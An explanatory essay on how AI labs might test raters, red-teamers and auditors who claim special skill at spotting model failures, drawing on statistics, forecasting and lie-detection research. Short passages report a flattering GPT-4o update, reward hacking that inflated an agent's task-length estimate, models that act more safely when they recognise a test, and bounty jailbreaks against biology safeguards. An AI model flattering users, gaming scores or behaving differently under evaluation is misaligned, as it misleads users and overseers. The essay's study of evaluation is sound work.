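# Validating human evaluators who claim special skill at spotting AI failures

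## What evaluators claim and what would prove it

Companies that build artificial intelligence models use both people and software to find out how those models behave. Some of these people grade a model's answers, some try to provoke bad ones, and others investigate a model or a company and write a report. A few say they are unusually good at noticing subtle misbehavior that colleagues and automated checks miss, such as an answer shaded to please the user. The claim can be plausible. Before OpenAI released an overly flattering update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025, some of its expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. A lab that could reliably identify people with this skill would have reason to give their warnings more weight, but it would first have to know exactly what each person claims and what evidence would confirm it.

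### Raters, red-teamers and auditors

An "evaluator" is anyone who judges or probes an AI system's behavior. A rater is an evaluator who labels outputs that someone else has selected, for example as safe or unsafe, better or worse than another answer, or four out of five. According to *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), developers treat these labels as the correct answers in benchmarks and use them to train safety classifiers and reward models. Reward models predict which answers people will prefer, and those predictions steer a language model's training, so a rater's blind spot can end up in the model.

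A red-teamer tries to make a system fail. The U.S. military coined the term for members of its own forces who played the enemy in war games. According to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), a red-teamer typically submits the prompt, the model's response, a category, a risk level and notes on how they chose that level. OpenAI's staff then decide whether the example breaks a policy, and sometimes build an automated test from it. For the image generator DALL-E 3, they had GPT-4 write more prompts like the red-teamers' and used a classifier to check that the system refused or rewrote the offending requests.

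An auditor investigates a system or company and reports a conclusion to others. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists outside teams that test a model with their own methods, reviewers who check how OpenAI measured a risk, and subject experts who try realistic tasks and score the results. These assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish. Anyone who judges an auditor by such publications therefore sees only work that the audited company has approved.

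### How labs choose evaluators

Red-teaming draws on salaried staff, outside vendors, crowdworkers and volunteers. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) notes that companies disclose little about who does the work or whose values define a failure. Published selection methods rely heavily on credentials. *GDPval* (2025), a test of AI models on professional tasks, required at least four years in the occupation, a strong resume, a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz. For *ProfBench* (2025), recruiters generally wanted two years at a well-known consultancy or bank, or a doctorate from one of the world's top 100 universities. Vendors for *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) used skill assessments, interviews, some conducted by AI, and a check of past employers. Referral is also common. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025),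 for example, recruited its 52 AI experts by word of mouth. All of these projects needed people who knew a profession or a field, and years of experience are reasonable evidence of that knowledge, but much weaker evidence that someone can spot a model misbehaving in ways that are hard to notice.

Reputation matters more in the selection of red-teamers. When OpenAI (2023) invited applications to its Red Teaming Network, its criteria included "demonstrated expertise or experience" in a relevant domain, a passion for safety and no conflicts of interest. They did not include a test of skill. OpenAI first invited a "vetted list of trusted bio red-teamers" to its *GPT-5 bio bug bounty* (2025), which offered rewards for getting dangerous biological information past the model's safeguards. New applicants supplied their affiliation, a brief track record and a 150-word plan. Applicants to the current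 version, which OpenAI (2026) turned into a standing private program in July, supply their name, affiliation and experience.

Ouyang and colleagues (2022) tested candidate raters for *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* by comparing their flags on sensitive text with the researchers' own labels and grading sample answers the candidates wrote. The soft cutoffs were 75% agreement and 6 out of 7. They also asked candidates to self-report which topics and cultural groups they felt comfortable judging, and made the final choice subjectively. Catching something the researchers had missed would have lowered a candidate's agreement score, which is a problem for anyone looking for exceptional perception. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers gather such data, found no further information about rater selection for GPT-4 and the work that followed.

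Research papers don't give much more detail. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 284 papers from computational linguistics conferences of 2024 and 2025, all of which used people to judge long machine-written texts. It checks each paper for 20 items that a reader would want in order to repeat the evaluation, and gives credit for any mention. The median paper had 7. The review found that 65% gave no information on the recruitment platform, 46% included a figure for how well the evaluators agreed, and 22% described some procedure for ensuring quality. That last category includes training periods, pilot studies and repeat checks as well as tests of the evaluators, so the share of papers that reported a test is probably well below 22%. Among papers that gave some description of the evaluators, half used "domain experts", counting anyone the researchers called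 an expert. Some teams presumably did more than they wrote down, and safety teams inside labs may work differently, but outsiders have little evidence to judge from.

### Ground truth and the basic rates

Testing an evaluator requires ground truth, which is the correct answer to each test item, known independently of the person taking the test. Suppose a rater reads 1,000 transcripts of exchanges between a user and a model, and 50 of the transcripts contain a real failure. The rater flags 40 transcripts, and 20 of those flags are right.

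| | Real failure | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Not flagged | 30 | 930 | 960 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The hit rate is the share of real failures that the rater flags, here 20 of 50, or 40%. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound cases that the rater flags, here 20 of 950, or about 2%. The base rate is the share of all cases that contain a real failure, here 50 of 1,000, or 5%.

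This rater plainly has some skill. Forty random flags would have caught two failures on average, and the rater caught twenty. Yet half the flags are wrong, and the rater missed most of the failures. The share of flags that are correct also depends on the base rate. If only 5 of the 1,000 transcripts contained a failure, the same hit and false-alarm rates would yield about 2 correct flags and 21 wrong ones, and a manager might conclude that the rater had become less skilled.

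In ordinary work, a lab usually checks only the transcripts that a rater flags. It would see that 20 of the 40 flags were correct but miss the 30 failures among the other 960 transcripts, so it could not calculate the hit rate. To calculate it, someone has to check the unflagged transcripts for failures too, or plant known failures in advance.

### Four different claims

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that reports on AI models state which claim a test was designed to support. This also helps when testing human evaluators, who tend to conflate four claims about their own skill that need different evidence.

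The claim "I find failures" needs the least evidence, just one confirmed example. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) defined success in advance as a single prompt that gets the model to answer five forbidden biology questions from a fresh chat without triggering moderation. Anyone with access can rerun a winning prompt, so confirming that it works doesn't depend on the finder's credentials. But Gillespie and colleagues recount that an early Anthropic project gave several hundred untrained crowdworkers the job of making the model behave badly. If such workers can produce a failure in an afternoon, producing one is not evidence of special skill.

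An evaluator who claims "I find more than others do" has to be compared with others working under the same conditions. Ahmad and colleagues describe some red-teamers who receive a model before any safety measures are in place and others who receive the finished product. Failure counts from these two settings can't be used to judge who is better. Time, tools and assigned targets also have to match. *STAR*, a Google DeepMind study (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), made a fairer comparison. It tested whether people might be better at provoking hateful output about their own demographic group, since they know the tropes. Members of each group made half the attacks on it and outsiders made the other half, with instructions generated in the same way for both. The study found no significant difference in success. Raters must also be checked for false alarms, because a rater who flags all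 1,000 transcripts in a set will catch all 50 failures but wrongly flag the other 950.

Testing the claim "I find ones that automated checks miss" requires running the checks on the same cases and counting the confirmed failures that only the person caught. If software had already flagged 18 of the 20 failures in the table, the rater would have added two. People sometimes add much more. METR, an organization that estimates how long a task an AI agent can complete, first put GPT-5.4 at roughly 13 hours. According to OpenAI, the estimate fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, where a model exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. By contrast, *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) found that an automated judge agreed with clinicians about as well as the clinicians agreed with one another. In 4.5%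 of paired ratings, the judge gave a milder verdict where a clinician saw high potential for harm. A person claiming to beat the software would have to show it mostly on cases like those. The claim also becomes outdated as labs turn red-teamers' discoveries into new automated checks.

The claim "My silence means the model is sound" is by far the hardest to support. CSET (2025), a policy research center at Georgetown University, says that red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists but not that none does. An evaluator's silence is informative only if they would probably have spoken up had something been wrong, which depends on their hit rate. In the table, a transcript picked at random has a 5% chance of containing a failure. Once the rater has passed it, the chance is 30 in 960, or about 3%. That is a small change, even though the rater's false-alarm rate is excellent. A hit rate measured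 on crude failures also doesn't carry over to subtle ones.

Auditors face a further obstacle because a model may behave differently when it is tested. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, warns that some can now tell a test from real use and may act more safely in the test. *Scheming research*, Apollo's list of its assessments, records that it declined to give a formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes Anthropic's explanation that Apollo had seen no egregious misalignment in preliminary testing, but the model remarked so often that it was being tested that Apollo did not expect the results to provide much evidence. Declining was arguably the skilled thing to do, because a report of "nothing found" would have been accurate but would have misled many readers.

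### When the right label is in dispute

All of these calculations require knowing which transcripts contain a failure. This is often easy for factual errors, such as a citation to a court case that does not exist. Subtle misbehavior is harder to score, partly because the evidence may come late. Jafari and colleagues point out that the consequences of mental health advice unfold over months and years, so nobody can see them at the time of rating. The lab may have replaced the model before anyone learns whether a warning was right.

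The other difficulty is that competent people disagree. Jafari and colleagues had three certified psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot responses on eight factors, after a 90-minute session practicing with the rubric together. The team measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in the ratings that comes from real differences between responses rather than from raters or noise. The eight factors scored between 0.09 and 0.30, and by convention anything below 0.40 is poor. The psychiatrists disagreed more about responses on suicide and self-harm than about those on most other topics.

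Agreement was worst on whether a response was open enough about the chatbot's limits. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2 out of 5, including 163 of the 170 that a colleague had scored 4. Interviews showed that the stricter of the two gave high marks only when the chatbot reminded users that it was an AI and not a professional, while the other was satisfied if it did not pose as a therapist and suggested professional help. Both had read the responses correctly but disagreed about what a chatbot should tell its users, so each would fail a test scored with the other's labels. These figures should not be taken as typical of clinicians, because the panel had only three psychiatrists and a rater who hardly varies their scores lowers the agreement statistic whatever the reason. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, clinicians reached agreement of about 0.77 on a related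 task. The level of disagreement is evidently not fixed by the subject, and much of it seems to depend on the rubric and the material.

A disagreement about values can also look like a difference in perception. In the STAR study, raters who belonged to the group under attack judged that the model had broken the hate speech rule in 50% of dialogues, against 41% for other raters. They may have seen more, or they may have had a lower threshold, needing less suspicion before flagging. The raters' written reasons suggest some of each. Members of the group more often flagged dialogues that only alluded to it, and whether a phrase is an allusion is largely a question of fact, which an insider may be better placed to answer. They also more often flagged "positive" stereotypes, and whether those break the rule depends on what one thinks the rule is for. Other disputes arose because the instructions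 left it unclear whether a fictional story containing stereotypes counted as a violation.

A lab can sort these cases before it tests anyone by having several people label the items independently and give their reasons. It can then check disputed facts and rewrite unclear instructions. Weidinger and colleagues used a third rater, who read both sets of reasons whenever two scores differed by at least two points on a four-point scale. This produces a considered label, but on a question of values it is still one more person's judgment. Questions of values are therefore best left out of a test of perception. If the lab includes them, it should write down its standard and report the result as agreement with that standard. A high score would show that the evaluator shares the lab's view or can apply it, not that they see failures other people miss.

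## Track records that evaluators score themselves

Few evaluators who claim special skill at spotting AI failures have taken a test with settled labels. Most instead offer their own record of failures they found and warnings that came true. An honest person with ordinary skill can build an impressive record of this kind.

### How a record becomes inflated

A red-teamer who remembers finding twelve serious failures last year may be right about all twelve, but if she never counted her sessions, they could have come from 50 or from 2,000. Hunches are even harder to count, because there is no record of the ones that come to nothing. People remember the testers who felt that OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 was slightly off, because the update did turn out badly. To judge how well such a feeling predicts problems, OpenAI would have to know how often its testers felt the same about models that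 caused none.

People also misremember their own predictions. In *I Knew It Would Happen*, Fischhoff and Beyth (1974) asked students at two Israeli universities to estimate the chances of various outcomes of President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union. Weeks or months later, they unexpectedly asked the students to recall their estimates, or to reconstruct them if they had forgotten. About three-quarters of the students generally remembered giving higher odds than they had to events they believed had happened (67% after two weeks and 84% after three to six months). The shift could be large, with students typically recalling about 60% for an event they had originally given a 20% chance. The students had no reputation at stake, and an evaluator who does would presumably find it at least as easy to believe that they saw the problem coming.

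Writing down a vague warning doesn't help much. "Slightly off" would have fitted a model that was rude, evasive or careless with facts just as well as one that flattered its users. Suppose a warning could match any of ten kinds of problem, each with an independent 20% chance of appearing within a year. The chance that at least one appears is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, so an evaluator who gave every model that warning would be right about that often without examining any of them.

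Evaluators also often decide what counts as success after they know the outcome. Someone who warned that a model would deceive users might take credit when the model misquotes a source, or when its next version turns out to be deceptive. Each claim is defensible on its own, so an evaluator can make it without feeling dishonest.

### One record, scored by its author and by outsiders

Unlike most people who claim foresight, the inventor Ray Kurzweil published dated predictions. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* described the world of 2009. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) counted 147 predictions for that year and scored 115 as entirely correct, 12 as "essentially correct", 17 as partly correct and 3 as wrong. He used "essentially correct" for predictions he expected to come true within a year or two. Adding these to the entirely correct predictions gave him a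 score of 86%.

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher, had outsiders score the same predictions. *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013) reports that 42% of the nine volunteers' assessments were "true" or "weakly true" and 46% were "false" or "weakly false". A second group, working through the volunteering site Youtopia, gave harsher assessments, with 30% true and 57% false.

Predictions that came true late explain little of the gap. According to *Assessing Kurzweil: the gory details*, the volunteers judged the predictions against the world of 2011, which gave Kurzweil two extra years, and his own score was 78% even without the "essentially correct" group. Much of the disagreement seems to be about what words mean. Kurzweil predicted that personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewelry, and he marked this correct, citing music players worn on blouses and a jacket with 18 pockets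 for gadgets. He argued that "personal computer" should cover any computerized device that serves an individual. Armstrong told his volunteers to ask what a reader in 1999 would have understood, and to give no benefit of the doubt where a statement was ambiguous.

The two sides counted different numbers of predictions. Kurzweil counted 108 in the book in an earlier self-assessment, described in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, and later counted 147. Armstrong split the text into 172 statements. Splitting can raise or lower the score. One volunteer, commenting on Armstrong's results, had marked as false the prediction that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel. The next statement, that local roads would still be mostly conventional, predicted almost nothing but earned a full point because the volunteer marked it true.

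The outsiders' scores are not ground truth either. Armstrong recruited his volunteers from two internet forums, and commenters suggested that they might not know how far some technologies had spread. The two groups' scores differed by 12 percentage points on almost the same list of predictions. Still, neither was near Kurzweil's own 86%, and Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster who was very poor at assessing himself. An evaluator's record need not be this open to interpretation, because a failure in a transcript is usually easier to verify than a claim about what is "common" in society. But a warning that a model is "manipulative" would be just as open to interpretation.

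### Failures that nobody looks for

Even when claims are precise and scoring is strict, people who check only the transcripts an evaluator flags won't find the failures the evaluator missed. The rater in the earlier example caught 20 failures but missed another 30 among the 960 unflagged transcripts.

Now suppose user complaints later expose 3 of the 30 failures the rater missed. The rater can truthfully claim to have caught 20 of the 23 known failures, or 87%, even though the real hit rate is still 40%.

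People in this position may not realize how much they are missing. Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, studied lawyers and paralegals searching almost 40,000 documents to defend a large corporate lawsuit. The lawyers said they needed at least 75% of the documents relevant to each request, and each search continued until the lawyer stated in writing that it had met that standard. Blair and Maron then sampled documents that the searches had not retrieved, concentrating on parts of the collection likely to contain relevant ones. The lawyers judged these samples without knowing where they came from. On average, 79% of the retrieved documents were relevant, but the searches had found at most about 20% of the relevant documents. The 20% figure can't be applied to raters, who read every transcript rather than searching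 by keyword and so miss things for different reasons. The lawyers' mistaken belief that they had found enough is more relevant, because they too saw mostly good results and no sign of how much was missing.

The distortion grows when a flag makes people more likely to discover the truth. This happens with the polygraph, a lie detection test that records bodily reactions such as sweating during questioning, because examiners often learn that they were right only when a suspect confesses. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) gives an example with 300 guilty suspects, of whom 200 fail the test and 100 pass. Police press harder on those who fail, so 60 of them (30%) confess, compared with 10 (10%) of those who pass. A study of only the confirmed cases would put the test's hit rate at 60 out of 70, or 86%, when the true rate is 200 out of 300, or 67%.

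Iacono (2001), in *Forensic "Lie Detection"*, describes a more extreme version of this problem. If a study includes only cases in which someone failed a polygraph test and then confessed, the examiner will have been right in 100% of them. The study leaves out every error, because innocent people who fail have nothing to confess and guilty people who pass aren't interrogated. Iacono knew of one study that had avoided this by using cases in which the test had produced no confession and evidence emerged later. The polygraph was right about 57% of the innocent suspects. The study had no figure for guilty suspects, because the police had generally stopped investigating once someone failed.

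An AI lab can reread a transcript or rerun a prompt, so it doesn't depend on confessions. But it chooses where to look. If a respected auditor says a model seems deceptive, colleagues may keep probing until they find something, while a model the auditor passed doesn't get the same scrutiny.

### What people know about their own skill

People with an exceptional skill may be able to tell that they have it, however good or bad their records are. In *Subjective assessment for super recognition*, Bate and Dudfield (2019) tested this with 264 civilians who had contacted their laboratory believing they were "super-recognizers", people who are exceptionally good with faces. The participants first answered 20 questions about their skill in everyday life, scored out of 100 in total. They then took two tests, one of memory for faces and one of whether two photographs showed the same person.

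Only 71 of the 264 qualified as super-recognizers on both tests. Their self-ratings averaged 92, compared with 89 for the others. Of the 193 who fell short, 88 had rated themselves above the super-recognizers' average. The questionnaire distinguished the two groups even less well among 151 police officers who had answered an open call. The ten officers who qualified had an average self-rating of 80, compared with 79 for the rest, and one officer with a perfect score on the memory test had a self-rating of 77.

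People's belief in their own talent was some evidence of it. About 27% of the self-selected civilians qualified, compared with 2 of 100 ordinary civilians recruited online. The groups also differed in other ways, such as age, but asking for people who think they are good probably does attract more who are. Volunteering doesn't establish that a particular person is good, and some who pass once will not pass again. Bate and Dudfield cite an earlier study of 200 people who believed they were super-recognizers, in which 59.5% met the loosest standard and 2.5% performed consistently.

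Self-ratings were least useful for pairs of photographs that showed two different people. Across the civilian group, the correlation between the questionnaire and accuracy on these pairs was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Bate and Dudfield suggest that people judge themselves by the matches they remember making. Leaving a sound transcript alone is the equivalent in AI evaluation and is just as easy to forget, so evaluators may know least about their own false-alarm rates. Police officers' colleagues judged them somewhat better than they judged themselves. The colleagues' ratings had a correlation of 0.32 with the officers' face memory, compared with 0.11 for the officers' own single rating, but did not help predict accuracy on the different-person pairs.

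The way these skills were measured may partly explain the weak relationships. Kramer and Tree (2023), in *Investigating people's metacognitive insight into their own face abilities*, point out that questionnaires and laboratory tests often cover different situations. A questionnaire about recognizing old friends may be accurate but a poor predictor of how well someone matches photographs of strangers. Similarly, an evaluator could be right about being good at noticing flattery in conversation and still score poorly on a test about faulty code.

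Research on lie detection gives even less support to self-assessment. A meta-analysis published in 2006 combined 108 studies with 16,537 participants and found no significant relationship between accuracy and either confidence or experience. Police officers, judges and psychologists did no better than students. But most of these studies used artificial lies with little at stake and gave participants no sample of the speaker's normal behavior, so experienced people may have lacked the clues they rely on. An AI auditor can often get a sample of a model's normal behavior by running the model many times.

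DePaulo, Charlton and colleagues (1997), in *The accuracy-confidence correlation in the detection of deception*, found an average correlation of 0.04 between confidence and accuracy across 18 samples. According to *Confidence Can Be Used to Discriminate Between Accurate and Inaccurate Lie Decisions*, such figures mostly compare people with one another. That paper found that decisions made with high confidence were more accurate than those made with low confidence. Even if a person's general confidence doesn't predict their accuracy, their confidence in a particular decision may therefore still be a useful signal.

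A self-scored track record is probably more useful for some tasks than for others. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026), experts rated their confidence from 1 to 5 for each of 384 judgments. Their confidence averaged 3.58 when they were right and 3.46 when they were wrong, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. *Telling Students to Evaluate Does Not Make It Happen*, a study of AI-assisted writing, is closer to a rater's work. Students caught about 54% of the errors researchers had planted, and their satisfaction with the finished work was unrelated to how many they caught. Nobody asked them how many errors they thought they had found, so they may have known they were missing some.

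### A log that others can check

An evaluator can avoid most of these problems by keeping a log of predictions. Each entry needs a date that the evaluator can't change later, must be complete before anyone knows the outcome, and must be precise enough to be proved wrong. "This model is manipulative" is too vague to test. Colleagues can test "If a user with a mistaken medical belief objects twice, the model will back down in at least 3 of 10 new conversations" because it specifies what to run and which results would prove the evaluator wrong. If entries also include a confidence figure, such as 70%, someone can later check whether the evaluator was right more often when more confident.

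The log must include every case, so the rater above would have 1,000 entries, 960 of them marked "sound". Checking all 960 would be a lot of work, but a random sample is enough to estimate the hit rate. A sample of 200 would contain about six failures on average, and usually between two and ten. Scaling that range up to all 960 suggests between 10 and 48 misses, and a hit rate between roughly 30% and 70%. This range is wide, but it rules out the 87% that the rater could have claimed from known failures.

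The National Research Council proposed a log of routine polygraph examinations that would show exactly when a suspect admitted something and whether the examiner had just accused them of lying. An AI lab could likewise record who investigated each case, how long they spent on it, and whether they knew about the evaluator's flag. The lab could then check whether "confirmed" failures were simply the ones people had worked hardest to confirm.

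Someone other than the evaluator should do the scoring, ideally without knowing which cases the evaluator flagged. Even researchers can neglect this, and a well-known search for lie-detection "wizards" relied partly on a show of hands. Armstrong's procedure, described in *Assessing Kurzweil: the gory details*, is a better model. Each volunteer received the statements in a different random order, with written rules for ambiguous terms and instructions to judge only the exact statement in front of them. Outside scoring does take effort to organize, and only 9 of the 18 people who volunteered delivered assessments.

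Armstrong did not penalize trivial predictions, so "computers will get faster" would have counted as a success. That rule would suit a log less well, because an evaluator could fill it with equally safe warnings. A simple remedy is to have a colleague record judgments on the same cases at the same time, since a warning that everyone would have given shows no special perception. Sharing the cases also removes differences in opportunity. Bate and Dudfield note such differences among the police, where some jobs offer far more chances than others to recognize a face.

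Records of ordinary work include failures that nobody expected, while a test designer can plant only those that someone has already thought of. The failures in these records also occur at their natural frequency, mixed with the odd but harmless behavior that makes them hard to spot. Iacono makes a similar argument about polygraph studies that use mock crimes, where volunteers have little to lose and the results may not apply to real suspects. He considers real cases the best source of error rates, provided that researchers can establish the truth independently of the polygraph. The main drawback of records is that they accumulate slowly. If one transcript in 1,000 contains a certain kind of failure, a rater who reads 200 a week will need about a year to come across ten.

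## Choosing the best scorers from a large group

A test produces evidence much faster than a log of ordinary work. A lab could give 200 raters the same 40 transcripts, half of them containing a known failure, and see by the end of the day who scored best. It might then give the top scorers' warnings extra weight. But the best score depends partly on how many people took the test, and a top scorer may have no special skill.

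### How guessing produces high scores

Suppose none of the 200 raters can tell failures from sound transcripts, so each answer has an even chance of being right. A typical rater will get about 20 out of 40. The probability that a particular rater gets 28 or more, which is 70%, is

P(28 or more) = [C(40,28) + C(40,29) + … + C(40,40)] / 2⁴⁰ ≈ 0.0083

where C(40,28) is the number of ways to choose which 28 answers are right, and 2⁴⁰ is the number of possible sequences of right and wrong answers. The result, 0.83%, is small enough that a rater who took the test alone and scored 70% would have decent evidence of skill.

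With 200 raters, however, the lab should expect between one and two to reach 70% by luck (200 × 0.0083). The chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − 0.0083)²⁰⁰, or about 81%. In a group of 10 that chance would be 8%, and in a group of 1,000 the lab should expect about eight such people. The lab therefore can't judge how impressive a top score is without knowing how many people took the test.

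Short tests make this worse. On a ten-item test, a guesser has a 5.5% chance of getting at least eight right, so about 11 of the 200 raters would score 80% or more. A long test can have the same weakness if it contains few failures. If a rater reads 400 sound transcripts and ten with planted failures, the hit rate is still based on only ten items.

### The dispute over lie-detection "wizards"

The best-known search for exceptional perception had this problem. The psychologists Paul Ekman and Maureen O'Sullivan had reason to think that some people could detect lies unusually well. In 1991 they reported on about 500 professionals who watched ten one-minute clips of nurses describing a pleasant nature film. Half the nurses were watching gruesome medical footage instead. According to Science News' *Deception Detection*, most groups did about as well as chance, but nearly a third of the Secret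 Service agents judged eight of the ten clips correctly. In *A Few Can Catch a Liar* (1999), Ekman, O'Sullivan and Mark Frank reported that two law-enforcement groups and a select group of clinical psychologists had also been highly accurate.

In 2004, O'Sullivan and Ekman reported that they had found 29 "wizards" of lie detection after testing about 12,000 professionals. Everyone first took an opinion test, in which students lied or told the truth about a view they held strongly, for example on the death penalty. According to Science News, students who were believed earned $50 to $100, and the researchers threatened those who were not with two hours in a dark booth and blasts of noise, but never carried out the threat. People who judged at least 90% of the students correctly went on to a crime test, in which students described their part in a staged crime, and an emotion test, which used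 the nurses. "Ultimate wizards" scored at least 80% on both of these tests, and "penultimate wizards" did so on only one.

The researchers relied on people to report their own results on the opinion test, so anyone who miscounted or exaggerated could go on to the other tests. Someone with a high score might also not have reported it.

Charles Bond and Ahmet Uysal, psychologists at Texas Christian University, argued in 2007 that luck could account for the wizards. In a model based on the accuracy of all earlier judges, chance would produce 29 wizards if 2,248 of the 12,000 professionals had completed all the tests. A simpler calculation, which assumes that everyone who scored at least 90% on the opinion test took the other two, gives similar numbers. With ten items per test and even odds on each, a guesser has a 1.07% chance of reaching 90% on the opinion test and a 10.6% chance of scoring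 at least 80% on at least one of the others. Multiplying 12,000 by both probabilities gives about 14 wizards. The result is very sensitive to the assumed accuracy, rising to 53 if everyone is right 55% of the time, about the average in laboratory studies.

Bond and Uysal acknowledged that their argument had a serious gap because the number of people who took all three tests was unknown. Some who qualified may have declined to continue. They therefore offered another calculation that uses only the crime and emotion tests, leaving out the self-reported opinion scores. If people were as accurate on those two tests as student judges had been, 114 test-takers would be enough to produce 29 wizards by chance. They considered this approach more defensible. A pool of 114 is plausible, since about 129 of 12,000 guessers would score 90% on the opinion test even if everyone reported their scores honestly.

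Luck is a much poorer explanation for how many people did well on both tests. Science News gives a slightly later count of 15 ultimate and 16 penultimate wizards among more than 13,000 people. If 29 of 114 people pass at least one of two tests by luck, each person has about a 14% chance of passing each test, and only about two people should pass both. A larger group of guessers wouldn't explain the result either, because the roughly 5,000 needed to produce 15 ultimate wizards would also produce around 500 penultimate ones.

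Something other than luck probably raised these people's scores on both tests. It may have been skill or the way the researchers ran the tests. Critics complained that the procedures fell short of normal standards for psychological testing and that the researchers had not published them in full. If some people had more time, more help or a better idea of the answers than others, they would have done better on both tests without being better at detecting lies.

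In a later chapter, O'Sullivan (2013), in *Is Le Mot Juste?*, described 50 expert lie detectors who had scored at least 80% on two or more of the three tests. This is a looser standard. A guesser who takes all three tests has about a 0.86% chance of meeting it, compared with 0.11% under the earlier rule. But the chapter also contains a result that luck would be unlikely to produce:

| Experts | Number | Opinion test | Crime test | Emotion test |
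|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police | 18 | 88% | 88% | 69% |
| Therapists and psychologists | 10 | 89% | 61% | 82% |

O'Sullivan chose people for having high scores, so their high averages are not in themselves evidence of skill. The rule also allowed one weak test, so it is not surprising that each group had one. But if these people had merely been lucky, their weak test would have had nothing to do with their job, whereas the police were much better at judging lies about a theft and the therapists at judging lies about feelings. The groups are small, and many other comparisons were possible, so the result needs repeating with new people. If it holds up, it suggests that lie detection is a set of narrower skills, and the same may be true of spotting AI failures.

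In 2008, Charles Bond published a commentary on the studies from 1991 and 1999. Ekman, O'Sullivan and Frank responded in *Scoring and reporting* that he was accusing them of incompetence in one case and of suppressing data in the other. They rejected both charges and said that he had relied on a "tortured re-interpretation" of an unpublished manuscript, which he had kept for more than a decade and cited without permission. Whoever was right, a striking score means less if readers see only the best of many, whether the missing scores come from unpublished results or unreported test-takers.

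### How much people really differ

*Individual Differences in Judging Deception* (Bond and DePaulo, 2008) estimated how much people vary in their skill at detecting lies. It combined 247 samples in which a total of 12,704 people judged whether strangers were lying. Some of the variation in scores comes from luck, so the analysis estimated that part and removed it. The remaining standard deviation, a measure of how far people typically are from the average, was less than one percentage point. If ability follows a bell curve with an average of 54%, about 95% of people would have a true accuracy between 52% and 56%.

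The judges differed more in how readily they believed people, which helps explain why accuracy on lies and accuracy on truths had a correlation of −0.09. A skilled judge should do well on both, but someone who distrusts everyone will catch many lies and wrongly accuse many honest people, much like a rater with a low threshold for flagging.

Law, Jackson and colleagues (2018), in *It's the deceiver, not the receiver*, obtained similar results in two new studies. In one, 123 students in Sydney judged 12 recordings of people speaking German, which the students did not understand. In the other, 117 adults in Germany judged 18 recordings in their own language. The best Sydney student scored 75% and the best German participant 83%, but the scores in each study varied about as much as they would have if everyone had been guessing. Their standard deviations were 14.7 percentage points in Sydney and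 10.6 in Germany, while coin tosses would produce about 14.4 on a 12-item test and 11.8 on an 18-item test.

The speakers, by contrast, differed widely in how often they were judged correctly. In the German study, 18% of judges were right about one speaker and 90% about another. Law and colleagues suggest that high scores in some earlier studies may reflect speakers who were easy to read. Easy speakers can't fully explain the wizards' scores, because O'Sullivan reports average scores close to 50% on the three tests. But the differences between speakers are another reason for a lab to give all its raters the same transcripts.

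O'Sullivan objected to drawing broad conclusions from such data. Most of the people in these studies were college students, who had little experience of catching liars, little feedback on their judgments and little reason to try hard. The lies were usually trivial, so the liars may not have felt enough fear or strain to give themselves away. According to O'Sullivan, none of the thousands of college students who had taken the three tests qualified as an expert. Law and colleagues accept that their samples included no professionals and that police officers, for example, might differ.

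Aldert Vrij, a psychologist at the University of Portsmouth, gave 35 police officers four tests using recordings of real police interviews with suspects in crimes such as arson and murder. The officers' judgments were correct 70% of the time, well above the usual laboratory result. But Vrij told Science News that in his early results no officer was consistently good or bad, and none reached 80% overall. O'Sullivan and Ekman could therefore be right that high stakes make lies easier to detect, even if few people stand out. Still, 35 officers are far too few to rule out a talent that only one person in a thousand has.

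Bond and DePaulo's small standard deviation doesn't rule out a handful of wizards either. Suppose one person in 1,000 has a true accuracy of 80% and everyone else has 54%. The standard deviation of true accuracy would be √(0.001 × 0.999 × 26²), or about 0.8 percentage points, which is still below one. Very rare exceptions barely change the standard deviation, so a small one is strong evidence against many people having a substantial advantage but much weaker evidence against a few having one. Finding out whether those few exist requires testing the top scorers again.

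Gary Bond (not Charles Bond), a psychologist at Winston-Salem State University, showed 112 law enforcement officers and 122 students videotaped statements by paroled felons. Two women, both correctional officers with the Bureau of Indian Affairs, were more than 80% accurate at telling lies from truths. Those scores alone could have been due to luck, since a group of 234 people is likely to include a few lucky guessers. When he tested the two women again, they scored 90%. They also distinguished lies from truths well without being biased toward either answer.

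This is better evidence of individual skill than the original count of 29, because luck on one test doesn't help on the next. But it covers only two women judging one kind of speaker. They worked in corrections, so they may have had years of practice with similar people and might do no better than average with nurses or students. Still, Charles Bond and Uysal had left open the possibility that real wizards might be found, and these two women are good candidates.

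Much of this research may not carry over to AI evaluation. Some people in a large group can score well by luck on any test, but the finding that people hardly differ in skill comes from studies of judging strangers by their words and behavior, often with no way to check what they say. A rater looking for invented citations or faulty code can use knowledge and careful checking, and people clearly differ in both. Testing is needed to learn whether noticing subtle misbehavior in a model is more like checking code or judging strangers.

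### Why top scores fall on a second test

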